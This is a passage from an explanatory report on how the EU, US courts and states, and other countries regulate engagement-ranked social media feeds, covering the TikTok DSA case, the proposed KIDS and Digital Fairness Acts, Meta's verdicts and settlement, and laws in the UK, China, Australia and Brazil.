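Switching off autoplay or infinite scroll changes the interface, but the feed could still rank every video by how long it is likely to keep the user watching. The user would just have to tap or swipe more often. Making the recommender system "less engagement-oriented" would change its objective, but the phrase doesn't specify how much less or what should replace engagement.

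The demand to disable viewing time is much more specific. A Commission official told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model", and a simple score formula shows why. Suppose a feed gives a weight of 1 to a predicted like, 0.01 to each predicted second of viewing and −2 to a predicted tap on "not interested". These are the predictions for one user, with invented numbers:

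| Video | Chance of a like | Viewing time | Chance of "not interested" | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad monologue | 2% | 40 seconds | 5% | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| Woodworking | 4% | 15 seconds | 1% | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The sad video ranks first even though the user is more likely to reject it and less likely to like it. This matches the Commission's complaint that TikTok gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. Without viewing time, the woodworking video ranks first. Removing viewing time would also have removed most of what TikTok could learn from Amnesty's test accounts, which never liked, shared or followed anything.

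The change would also have a downside for users. Most people rarely press any button, so TikTok would have less information about their tastes and might recommend more videos that bore them. Someone who presses "like" on sad videos could still end up with a feed full of them.

TikTok could also remove viewing time from the formula but still use it to measure success. If engineers test twenty new formulas and the company adopts the one that keeps people in the app longest, time spent still shapes the feed. To change the objective, a decision would have to cover how TikTok chooses between formulas as well as how it scores videos. The Commission has the power to examine those tests.

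The DSA lets platforms pursue revenue as long as they deal with systemic risks, and does not require them to maximise their users' wellbeing. The threshold for mental and physical harm is "serious negative consequences", which an app that wastes an hour of someone's time without making them ill may not reach. The law also does not clearly help the students who would pay to have TikTok removed from their whole campus, because their complaint is that everyone else uses it.

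Officials told Martin that they were "looking more widely beyond TikTok" and that other platforms also lead users into rabbit holes. They described the case as a "scene setter" for the proposed KIDS Act, which would limit the use of engagement signals in recommendations to children.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, a separate EU law, the AI Act, has banned AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

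An ordinary feed will rarely meet all these conditions. Ranking videos by predicted viewing time is not clearly manipulative or deceptive, and it would be hard to prove that the ranking caused a particular user significant harm. The preamble also states that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

The AI Act's ban might apply to a system that directs a high-interest lender's ads to people who are behind on their bills. Unlike the DSA's rule on sensitive data, the ban expressly covers a person's economic situation. But a regulator would have to show that the system exploited that situation, that it led people to take loans they would not otherwise have taken, and that the loans caused them significant harm or were likely to.

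## The EU's proposed KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act

Under the DSA, the European Commission has to argue case by case that features such as endless scrolling create a serious risk. In 2026 it proposed two laws that would name such features. The KIDS Act, published on 17 September, would protect minors, and the Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November, would protect consumers of all ages. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that the term "addictive design" had never before appeared in the parts of an EU legislative text that create legal duties.

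Neither proposal is law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on each text and can change it first. Neither institution had taken a position on the Digital Fairness Act when it appeared, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The public could comment on the KIDS Act until 26 November, and the European Commission promises in *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act* to give both institutions a summary of the responses.

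Parliament's earlier resolutions suggest it may want stricter rules. In December 2023 it asked for a law against addictive design (European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*). In November 2025 it called for a minimum age of 16 for social media and a ban on the most harmful addictive practices, with other addictive features off by default for minors (European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

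### What the KIDS Act would require

Before the Commission published its proposal, its expert panel favoured a minimum age of 13 and France favoured 15, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The Commission unveils its EU Kids Act on Thursday*. The proposal uses both ages. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, explains that children under 13 generally could not have their own account on a social network or video-sharing service. At 13 and 14, they could use a "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises, with limits on features, contacts and screen time. From 15, they could open an account without permission, though the design rules would protect them until 18.

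The age limits would apply to services with certain risky features. *KIDS Act* (Wery, 2026) lists contact with strangers, livestreaming, recommendations based on profiling, and mechanisms that encourage non-stop use. A photo-sharing app without these features might escape the limits, which would give companies a reason to build one.

Article 9 contains the definition of addictive design. Social media and video-sharing services must not work in ways "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors". Galissaire lists the designs that the article identifies:

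- autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks
- notifications meant to pull minors back to the service
- rewards for posting or livestreaming
- pressure to return regularly or lose some benefit, as with a "streak" that ends if the user misses a day

The words "or likely" mean that a company could break the rule without intending to. Internal documents like Meta's graphic linking fewer notifications to less time spent could help prove intent, but a regulator could also rely on evidence of what a feature does.

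The sources differ on how far the proposal would change recommendations. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, reports that it would ban "profiling-based recommender feeds" for minors, while Martin's report on the TikTok case describes only a limit on the use of engagement signals. Under a full ban, a 16-year-old would get only the non-profiled feed that the DSA makes optional, whereas under a limit the system could still learn her interests from what she asked to see. Either rule would change the objective of teenagers' feeds more directly than the DSA does.

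The design rules would protect every user unless the company had established that the user was over 18, so adults who never completed an age check would get the same restrictions as teenagers. Companies that profit from endless feeds would have a strong incentive to check as many adults as possible, which worries privacy advocates and the industry. Agustín Reyna, director of the European Consumer Organisation, told The New York Times that age verification "is not a silver bullet" and raises its own privacy concerns. Daniel Friedlaender of the technology lobby group CCIA Europe warned that so much data about ages and identities would attract criminals. The Commission plans to offer its own age-checking software, which it says will preserve privacy.

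The KIDS Act would require very large platforms to show the Commission that their services are safe by design, instead of leaving the Commission to prove that they are not. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen calls this "reversing the burden of proof". The published experiments don't isolate the harm done by autoplay or endless scrolling. That uncertainty helps a company defend itself under the DSA, but it would count against the company under the KIDS Act. The change could also lead to bans on harmless features, since it is difficult to prove that a feature doesn't encourage compulsive use in anyone.

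LaCasse reports that an independent auditor would examine new products, fines could reach 6% of worldwide annual revenue, and the Commission would have to finish investigations within 90 days. By comparison, the DSA case about TikTok's addictive design was still open nine months after the preliminary finding.

### Deceptive interfaces, ads and prices

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which tells each country what its own law must achieve, with a regulation that would apply directly throughout the EU. The proposed regulation covers shops as well as apps, so Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call the Act's title a misnomer in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

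Article 10 would ban any online interface "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. An annex lists ten practices that would be illegal in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, mentions repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, deliberately complicated ways of refusing, and fake notifications, such as an alert that lures someone back to an app for a message nobody sent.

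Apple, Google and TikTok argued in the public consultation that existing law deals with the harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The DSA contains a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law addresses. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing consumer law often prohibits these practices, but says they spread anyway because regulators have to prove unfairness through a complicated assessment each time. A list of banned practices would make unfairness easier to prove.

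The proposal also states that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects. Sibony and colleagues describe this as a clarification of how authorities already interpret the old directive. It still matters for feeds because manipulating someone into another hour of scrolling can then count as unfair even if they buy nothing, whereas the DSA may not cover that loss of time.

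Article 12 would change little for advertising on Facebook or TikTok, because it exempts online platforms that the DSA already covers. It would make other businesses, such as online shops, follow the DSA's bans on showing profiled ads to known minors and on profiling with sensitive data.

In its impact assessment, which compares possible policies, the Commission preferred an option that included a wider ban on personalised ads exploiting people's vulnerabilities. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 omits this ban. An ad system could therefore still learn to show a high-interest lender's ads to people who are behind on their bills.

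Authorities might use the law's general ban on unfair practices instead. Article 5(3) recognises that people can be vulnerable because of misfortune or circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can depend on circumstances as well as on age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that exhaustion or loneliness can also change how someone responds to commercial pressure, but a person who is merely tired and lonely would probably not meet Article 5(3)'s high threshold.

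Article 13 would restrict personalised pricing. For example, a game might charge more for extra lives when its data suggest that a player will pay almost anything to continue. The article would prohibit this if harm was reasonably likely and the company knew with reasonable certainty that the player was a minor or vulnerable. The company would not have to collect extra data to find out, so software that predicts willingness to pay could single out compulsive players without anyone at the company knowing they were vulnerable.

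### An off switch for adults

The Digital Fairness Act would address addictive features mainly by letting people turn them off. According to Stanciuc's (2026) summary in *Digital Fairness Act*, Article 17 would require services to offer this choice for features "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use". Domínguez de Olazábal's examples include autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI.

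The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer's experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that the proposal leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies "deliberately design, test and profit from". She expects a repeat of what happened with cookie banners, which companies made so tedious to refuse that people blamed the law.

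Evidence on default settings supports this objection. If people treated autoplay as they treated Meta's option to hide like counts, 72,000 of an app's 10 million adult users would have autoplay off if it were on by default, compared with 3.5 million if it were off by default. Autoplay is a different feature, and the real numbers could be higher, especially if the app offered the choice prominently.

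The Commission also has evidence of demand for a stricter default. In its consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in to such features. This figure does not measure public opinion, because respondents chose to take part and it excludes those who opposed action. Some people like autoplay, and turning it off by default would make them look for a setting too, but they would have to do so only once and would know which feature they were missing.

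Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argued in *Digital Fairness Act*, a brief for the new law, that manipulative and addictive designs "predictably stem from the incentives of engagement-driven business models". In May, von der Leyen similarly blamed business models that treat children's attention "as a commodity" (Malay Mail, 2026). Off switches would leave those incentives and the feed's objective in place.

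The Commission could add to the lists in Articles 10 and 17 through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. Parliament or the Council could object, but they would not have to pass a new law each time a company devised a new tactic. EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the Council, so companies may challenge additions that change those elements. Sibony and colleagues support the power and want it to cover unfair offline practices too.

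The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaches that affect much of the EU. Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, attributes these fines to a separate enforcement reform, while the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog attributes them to Article 35 of the Digital Fairness Act. Either way, the Commission's power to investigate would come from the enforcement reform. Companies would have 12 months to comply after the Digital Fairness Act entered into force, which the blog describes as short for redesigning so many interfaces.

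### How one app would have to change

Imagine a very large video app with an endless personalised feed, streaks, night-time notifications and coins that viewers buy to reward creators. If both proposals passed unchanged, it would need at least two versions:

| Feature | Minors and users of unconfirmed age | Confirmed adults |
|---|---|---|
| Account | None under 13, supervised at 13–14, their own from 15 | Their own |
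| Endless feed and autoplay | Only with meaningful breaks | On, with an off switch |
| Recommendations from profiling | Banned, or limited in the signals used | Allowed, with the non-profiled option that the DSA requires |
| Streaks | Banned if they pressure users to return | On, with an off switch |
| Notifications during sleeping hours | Banned | Allowed unless deceptive |
| Coins | Price in real money; off for minors until a parent approves | Price in real money |

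The advertising rules would barely change, since the DSA already covers this app. Its managers could keep the same objective for confirmed adults and continue to judge new features by time spent. If maintaining two versions were too expensive, they might give everyone the calmer one, but the adult version would probably earn enough to justify the cost.

Galissaire notes that a single feature could fall under the DSA, the KIDS Act, the AI Act and consumer law at once, with different authorities responsible for each. CCIA's Friedlaender argues that this duplication would weaken protection. The KIDS Act would require the authorities to coordinate, which may help, but companies would still be unsure whose interpretation to follow.

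Domínguez de Olazábal raises a related problem within the Digital Fairness Act. A streak might be manipulative enough to break Article 10 even if users can turn it off under Article 17. She wants lawmakers to clarify that an off switch is no defence for manipulation.

### The dispute over "addictive"

Patrick Grady of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, calls addictive design a "made-up category". In a statement published by ITIF (2026), he says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction. He also accuses the Commission of confusing addiction with attention and engagement.

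Grady is right that the diagnosis is not established, but neither proposal requires one. Their definitions refer to how people use a service, so lawmakers could delete the word "addictive" without changing the duties much. There is also good evidence, such as Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment with limit-setting tools, that many adults use apps more than they want to. But this evidence doesn't show that the Commission has listed the right features.

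Grady also argues that defining addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use raises the question of whether books and television are addictive. The answer matters for television because the law would cover streaming services, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). A function that automatically starts the next episode might therefore need an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal suggests that apps differ from books because companies continually test how to keep people online for longer than they intended.

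A regulator still can't tell from that distinction when use becomes excessive. If autoplay lengthens the average visit from 20 minutes to 25, people may have enjoyed the extra five minutes or regretted them. A regulator could ask users afterwards whether they had meant to stay, or let them try the service with and without autoplay and see which they keep. Without a test like these, Grady's warning of "arbitrary and inconsistent enforcement decisions" is reasonable.

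### The estimate of €13.7 billion

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the Digital Fairness Act could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that this includes the value of lost time as well as financial losses. The total comes to about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. It covers all the proposed measures, including those against subscription traps and hidden costs, so it does not measure the harm done by feeds alone.

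To put a price on lost time, one has to estimate how many hours people would save and what each hour is worth. The result can depend heavily on the hourly value chosen. In an invented example, if 10 million adults turned off autoplay and each saved ten minutes a day, they would regain about 608 million hours a year, worth €3 billion at €5 an hour or €9.1 billion at €15.

The saving depends just as much on how many people use the off switch. If only 1 million people used it, the saving would fall to between €0.3 billion and €0.9 billion. Users might also spend part of the time saved on another app, as people did when they left Facebook and Instagram, and an hour moved from one feed to another may be worth nothing to them.

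## Court cases and laws outside the EU

In the United States, pressure on feeds has come mostly from lawsuits and state laws. Both have to overcome the protections that online platforms have under the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech and a 1996 statute called Section 230.

### Suing over design

Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of something someone else posted. If a man libels his neighbour on Facebook, she can sue him but not Facebook. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court used a common three-part test for this immunity. The defendant must run an interactive online service, the lawsuit must treat it as the publisher or speaker of information, and someone else must have provided that information. A company that meets all three conditions can often end a case before trial.

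The First Amendment protects editorial choices from government interference, including by courts and legislatures, so a state can't tell a newspaper which letters to print. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the same principle protects a platform that compiles other people's posts into a feed according to its own content standards. The justices left open whether it also protects a feed that responds only to how users behave, which is roughly how pure engagement ranking works.

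Plaintiffs have avoided both protections by suing over how a product works. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because the parents blamed Snap for its own filter, not for a user's photo. In 2025 the Nevada Supreme Court reasoned similarly about features meant to keep young people on TikTok.

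Endless scrolling is a harder case than a speed filter. A company can argue that the harm comes from the content, because nobody would keep scrolling through dull posts. Plaintiffs can answer that a teenager watching the same videos would lose less sleep if the feed stopped at 11 p.m. Both arguments have some force, because the harm depends on the videos and the endless feed together.

Recommendations are an even harder case, because publishers also choose what to show people. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 covered Facebook's recommendations. Another federal appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to her. The judges reasoned that TikTok's algorithm was the company's own expression, and that Section 230 protects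 a company only from liability for other people's expression.

Under *Anderson*, a platform that describes its feed as its own speech to gain First Amendment protection weakens its claim that Section 230 also covers the feed.

Plaintiffs can also sue over what a company said about its product. Section 230 doesn't apply to the company's own statements, and the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial claims.

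### Two verdicts in March 2026

A 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. claimed at trial in Los Angeles that heavy use of Instagram and YouTube in childhood had caused her mental health problems. The judge told jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts she had seen. On 25 March 2026 the jury found against both companies, which had denied the claims, and awarded her $6 million.

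Meta takes in $6 million, the size of the award, about every 16 minutes at its 2025 rate of revenue. The verdict matters more as a test case, because many other families have brought similar claims. A thousand awards of the same size would total $6 billion.

The day before, a New Mexico jury had found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading people about the risks of its platforms. To count the violations, jurors had to decide how many under-18s in the state had used the platforms but would not have done so if they had been properly informed. They settled on 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total.

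The judge then heard a separate claim that Meta had created a public nuisance. New Mexico's courts have applied this old legal idea to contaminated groundwater, a junkyard and a rowdy dance hall. On 6 August the judge upheld the claim, relying partly on Meta's internal documents and on estimates of the harm to teenagers' health. He rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the state's claim concerned the platforms' features, not users' posts.

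The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, of which $420 million is for treatment and $90 million for screening. The state had asked for a 15-year programme, but he allowed five years because a longer one would pay for harms that don't yet exist. He also reduced the sum because other companies share the blame. Together with the jury's penalty, Meta owes $942 million, a little under two days of its 2025 revenue.

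Meta must also limit under-18s in New Mexico to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram combined, an average of three hours a day. This would not affect most teenagers. But the heaviest 1% of Facebook users among the state's teenagers spent at least 290 minutes a day on that app, or 145 hours in a 30-day month, and would have to cut their use by more than a third. Because the limit is monthly, a teenager could still spend ten hours on the apps in one day.

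The order lasts for five years. If Meta appeals and posts a bond, the five years stop running until the appeal ends.

### Why the judge left the algorithm alone

New Mexico also asked for changes to Meta's recommendation algorithm. The judge refused, using a comparison that Meta's lawyers had suggested. He compared the platforms to a factory, the posts and ads to its product, and the harm to children to its pollution. On this view, a court can order the factory to stop polluting but can't close it or run it.

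The judge called the state's requests about the algorithm "vague and aspirational" and compared granting them to putting a factory into receivership. The requests would also have changed how Meta displays other people's posts, so he thought they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230.

The judge also left autoplay and infinite scroll unchanged, although he found that they help make the apps very hard for many teenagers to put down. Both features affect how users see content, and Meta's rivals use them as well. An order against Meta alone could have damaged its business while teenagers moved to other apps. He concluded that legislators or the executive need to address these features, because they can regulate the whole industry.

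The complaint about vagueness seems the easiest to answer. An order not to use predicted viewing time when ranking posts for teenagers would be specific, and an inspector with access to the code could check it. A law covering every large platform would deal with the competition problem. The constitutional objection is more serious, though the state could use *Moody* to argue that a feed that merely follows users' behaviour may have weaker protection than one that applies a company's editorial standards. Meta's researchers suggested that teenagers' feeds largely follow their behaviour.

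The factory comparison also fits ranking poorly. A factory can filter its smoke and keep making the same goods. If ranking by engagement is what harms some teenagers, the harm comes from the product itself rather than from a by-product that can be filtered out.

The judge did bar Meta from recommending a New Mexico minor's account to an adult who isn't already connected to the minor. He considered such recommendations the greatest source of danger from sexual exploitation. The restriction removes these accounts from the ones the software can recommend, but it can still rank the rest by how likely the adult is to engage with them.

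Where the judge would not order Meta to change features, he required it to give teenagers information instead. Meta must show teenagers a weekly banner linking to safety material. New teenage users must also see a daily screen for their first 30 days, covering subjects such as rabbit holes and how to reset the algorithm. TikTok's own test suggests this approach may have little effect, since its 60-minute prompt barely reduced teenagers' use.

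### Meta's settlement with 47 states

In the largest case, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial against Meta in a federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026. The trial was expected to last through October (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*), but on 26 August Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. It admitted no wrongdoing (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*).

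Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years, an average of at most $1.71 billion a year, or about three days of its 2025 revenue. According to Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, the company had told the court that penalties in the case could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought such a sum unlikely, if not impossible.

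The federal judge approved the deal with 29 states on the day it was announced, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reports that each state needs its own consent judgment before it receives any guaranteed money. The first payment was due by 26 September 2026 and the next is due on 15 January 2027.

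Florida, New Mexico and Texas are missing from the list of participants in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta itself put the cost at $18 billion, which apparently includes a separate award to Texas. New Mexico has its own judgment, and its terms differ from the settlement's in several ways:

| Subject | New Mexico order | Settlement |
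|---|---|---|
| Time on Facebook and Instagram | 90 hours a month | 2 hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Overnight access | No block | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the block |
| Notifications | Mostly off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and in school hours | Off by default at the same times |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees | Hidden |
| Autoplay and personalised feed | Unchanged | Users can turn them off |
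| Checks on compliance | Meta reports twice a year | Independent auditor |

A supervising parent can override the Meta settlement's rule on like counts, according to AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, although California's attorney general calls the rule a ban. The settlement also prohibits filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and requires Meta to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

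The auditor may be one of the more useful parts of the settlement. The auditor will have wide access to information, can take concerns directly to the attorneys general, and will assess both whether Meta has introduced the safety features and how well they work. The audits will last five years, according to EPIC, a US privacy group. In New Mexico, by contrast, the judge refused to appoint a monitor because the state hadn't defined what the monitor would measure.

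The Tech Brew's *The $1 trillion Meta trial that wasn’t* argues that Meta probably got exactly what it wanted from the deal, since it avoided a drastic redesign and left much of the work to parents. Jackson reports that other critics object on free speech grounds, saying the states won concessions that a law or court order could not constitutionally have imposed. A company may agree to restrict its own speech, but Meta had strong reasons to agree when it faced a $1.4 trillion claim, and the teenagers whose access it restricts took no part in the negotiations.

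Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok settled the first federal case brought by a school district in May 2026, according to the *Tech Oversight Project Statement on Big Tech’s MDL Settlement* (2026). Hundreds of districts have sued, and the settlement doesn't end the other lawsuits. The next trial, in a case brought by the Tucson Unified School District in Arizona, was then scheduled for January 2027.

#### The money that depends on rivals

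About 30% of the settlement money depends on what Meta's competitors do. Ortutay and Chan report that Meta will release this part, about $5.3 billion, only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and make matching payments. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) adds Snap to the list of companies that must settle.

If the rivals accept similar terms, the protections on Meta's own apps also become stricter. The daily limit falls from two hours to one, and the overnight block expands to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

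This is a practical answer to the competition problem that troubled the New Mexico judge. Adults who left Instagram in the 2020 election experiment spent essentially all of the freed time on other apps. If teenagers behave similarly, a limit on Meta's apps alone would mostly send them to TikTok and YouTube. Meta therefore has a reason to want the same rules for its rivals, even if that costs it about $530 million a year. The states have a reason to pursue those rivals because success would bring in money from them and more from Meta.

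TikTok and YouTube have less reason to join voluntarily, because while they stay out they can gain the hours that teenagers can no longer spend on Instagram. They might still settle if they expect to lose in court.

### Does the settlement change the objective?

The published terms don't require Meta to change the formula that ranks a teenager's personalised feed. They limit when and for how long the teenager can see the feed, and offer a way to leave it. Amnesty International's tests of TikTok showed that a feed can fill with videos about mental health in much less than two hours.

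A time limit weakens a company's incentive to keep its heaviest users on its apps for longer. Suppose that one teenager would spend 200 minutes a day on Meta's apps and another would spend 60, and that a new recommendation formula would raise each figure by 10%. Without a limit, the company gains 20 minutes from the first teenager and 6 from the second. With a two-hour limit, the first teenager stays at 120 minutes under either formula, so the company's total gain falls from 26 minutes to 6, a reduction of more than three-quarters.

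Meta would still gain by getting a user who stays for 60 minutes to stay longer, and adults have no time limit. If engineers test one formula on all users, adults' behaviour will probably determine which version they choose. Meta can also earn more from the same two hours by showing more ads or choosing them better.

The non-personalised feed would remove engagement ranking for anyone who uses it. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell reaches landmark settlement with Meta* describes prompts that will give teenagers clear options to turn off autoplay and the personalised feed. EPIC adds that parents can make either choice the default for their child. These prompts should work better than a setting hidden in a menu. But few people change defaults, so the share of teenagers who switch feeds may well stay small.

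The overnight block addresses the late-night use that Meta's own researchers had measured among teenagers. Because only a parent can lift it, the block is much stronger than a reminder, provided that Meta knows the user is a teenager and the teenager doesn't have a second account. An expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) expects determined teenagers to find ways round the limits, although Meta will try to identify secondary accounts.

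Massachusetts expects the protections to start four to six months after the settlement, between late December 2026 and late February 2027. Nobody can measure their effects until then. Because the terms differ between states, researchers could later compare changes in teenagers' sleep in states with and without an overnight block.

### American laws on "addictive feeds"

California and New York have both passed laws that regulate feeds. California's SB 976, signed in 2024, prohibits platforms from giving under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. It defines this as a feed that selects or ranks users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the viewer has chosen to follow.

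This definition of an addictive feed depends on the data the feed uses, not the habits it creates. A chronological feed would not count as addictive even if a 15-year-old refreshed it 200 times a day, but a feed ranked by predictions of her survey answers would. Unless a parent consents, the law therefore denies teenagers both engagement ranking and the most promising alternatives to it. The EU's non-profiled option has the same weakness, but users can choose whether to turn it on.

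NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, challenged the law in federal court. In December 2024, a district judge blocked its limits on notifications at night and during school hours but left its feed restrictions in place. In September 2025, a federal appeals court largely upheld the ruling and also blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default.

The appeals judges held that whether the First Amendment protects a personalised feed depends on how each company's feed works, so NetChoice couldn't bring that challenge on behalf of all its members. They also suggested that an algorithm that only gives users what their behaviour indicates they want is probably not expressive.

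Meta (2025) then filed its own complaint in November, arguing that the law unconstitutionally stops it from curating posts for users aged 13 to 17 and that *Moody* protects this kind of compilation. To win on that ground, it would help Meta to show that its feeds reflect its own judgements about content. A company that only maximised engagement might therefore have a weaker free speech claim than one that tried to promote good posts.

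These rulings also support the critics of the settlement. By September 2025, federal courts had stopped California from requiring hidden like counts and limits on notifications, two of the measures that Meta accepted in August 2026. The New Mexico judge ordered both because he considered them the features least connected with content. Judges evidently disagree about the boundary between design and speech.

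New York's 2024 SAFE for Kids Act requires a parent's consent before a platform can give a minor a personalised feed or send notifications about such a feed between midnight and 6 a.m. The requirements take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. The attorney general's office published draft rules in September 2025.

In the experiments on adults, chronological feeds reduced the time people spent on the platforms but didn't clearly improve their wellbeing. Such laws could affect teenagers differently.

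### Britain, China, Australia and Brazil

Other countries have chosen different things to regulate, and most of their laws leave the objective alone:

| Country | Main restriction | Ranking by engagement |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Harmful kinds of content in children's feeds | Allowed for whatever passes the filter |
| China | Algorithms that lead users into addiction | Prohibited if it has that effect |
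| Australia | Accounts for under-16s | Allowed for everyone else |
| Brazil | Features that prolong minors' use, and profiled ads | Allowed, with controls for families |

#### Content in the UK

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, platforms have had specific duties towards children since July 2025. The regulator, Ofcom, expects services whose recommender systems pose a significant risk to keep pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. It also expects them to make other harmful material, such as violent or bullying posts, less prominent.

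The British rules change a feed more than a time limit does, because they restrict what a company's software may recommend. The software can still rank the remaining posts by how likely they are to keep a child watching. An American state would struggle to copy these rules, because courts apply the strictest First Amendment test to laws that single out posts by their subject.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For Meta, 10% of 2025 revenue would be about $20 billion, which is more than the maximum cost of its settlement with the American states.

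#### The algorithm in China

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, come closest to regulating what the algorithms optimise for. They ban companies from using models that induce addiction or excessive spending, and require them to review their algorithms regularly. Companies must also give users a convenient way to switch off personalised recommendations, and let them choose or delete the labels used to profile them. Services capable of influencing public opinion must register details of their algorithms with the government.

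The Chinese rules don't define how much use counts as addiction, so a company could comply by persuading an official rather than by meeting a fixed standard. They set a maximum fine of only 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), although regulators have other ways to put pressure on a company.

The same rules require platforms to promote "mainstream" values. A government that can decide what a feed should maximise can use that power to protect children's sleep, but also to promote its own politics. American courts guard against this political use, which also makes rules to protect children harder to pass.

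China has also tried strict time limits. Since 2021 Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, has restricted users under 14 to 40 minutes a day and blocked them overnight. The best evidence on such limits in China concerns games. Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined more than seven billion hours of play from before and after a 2019 government rule that restricted minors to 90 minutes on most days. They found no credible sign that heavy play had declined. Their data covered players of all ages and only part of the industry, so they could have missed a reduction among children, but the result is a reason not to assume that a legal limit changes behaviour.

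#### Accounts in Australia

Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Companies can be fined up to A$49.5 million, but there are no fines for children or parents. The law doesn't change how platforms rank feeds, so teenagers who join at 16 get the ordinary feed. Under-16s can still watch videos on services that work without an account, such as YouTube.

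By mid-January 2026, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to the Australian government. This shows that the companies acted, but one child may have had several accounts, and some children will have opened new ones with a false age. The figure also doesn't measure changes in sleep or happiness.

Few people want to be the only one to leave an app, and no change to a feed would solve that problem. A nationwide minimum age could help, because each child misses less by being absent if the whole school class loses its accounts. But if half the class gets round the rule, the children who obey it may be worse off than before.

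#### Features and advertising in Brazil

Brazil's law on children's digital safety, known as the ECA Digital, took effect in March 2026. It applies to any online product that minors are likely to use. Under-16s may have a social media account only if it is linked to a parent's or guardian's account. Companies must by default limit features that artificially prolong use, such as autoplay, rewards for time spent and notifications. Families must also be able to control personalised recommendations and switch them off.

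The law bans using profiling to target advertising at children and adolescents. A platform can still show a 14-year-old ads based on the video she is watching, so her attention still has some commercial value. But the platform has one less reason to record her behaviour in detail, because it can't use those records to target ads more precisely.

Brazil's rules on autoplay are closer to the EU's proposed KIDS Act than to the American settlement, under which autoplay stays on until a teenager or parent turns it off. Brazil can fine a company up to 10% of its revenue in the country, with a ceiling of 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation. Meta took in that much revenue worldwide about every 24 minutes in 2025, so for the largest companies the threat of repeated fines or a suspension of the service will matter more than any single fine.
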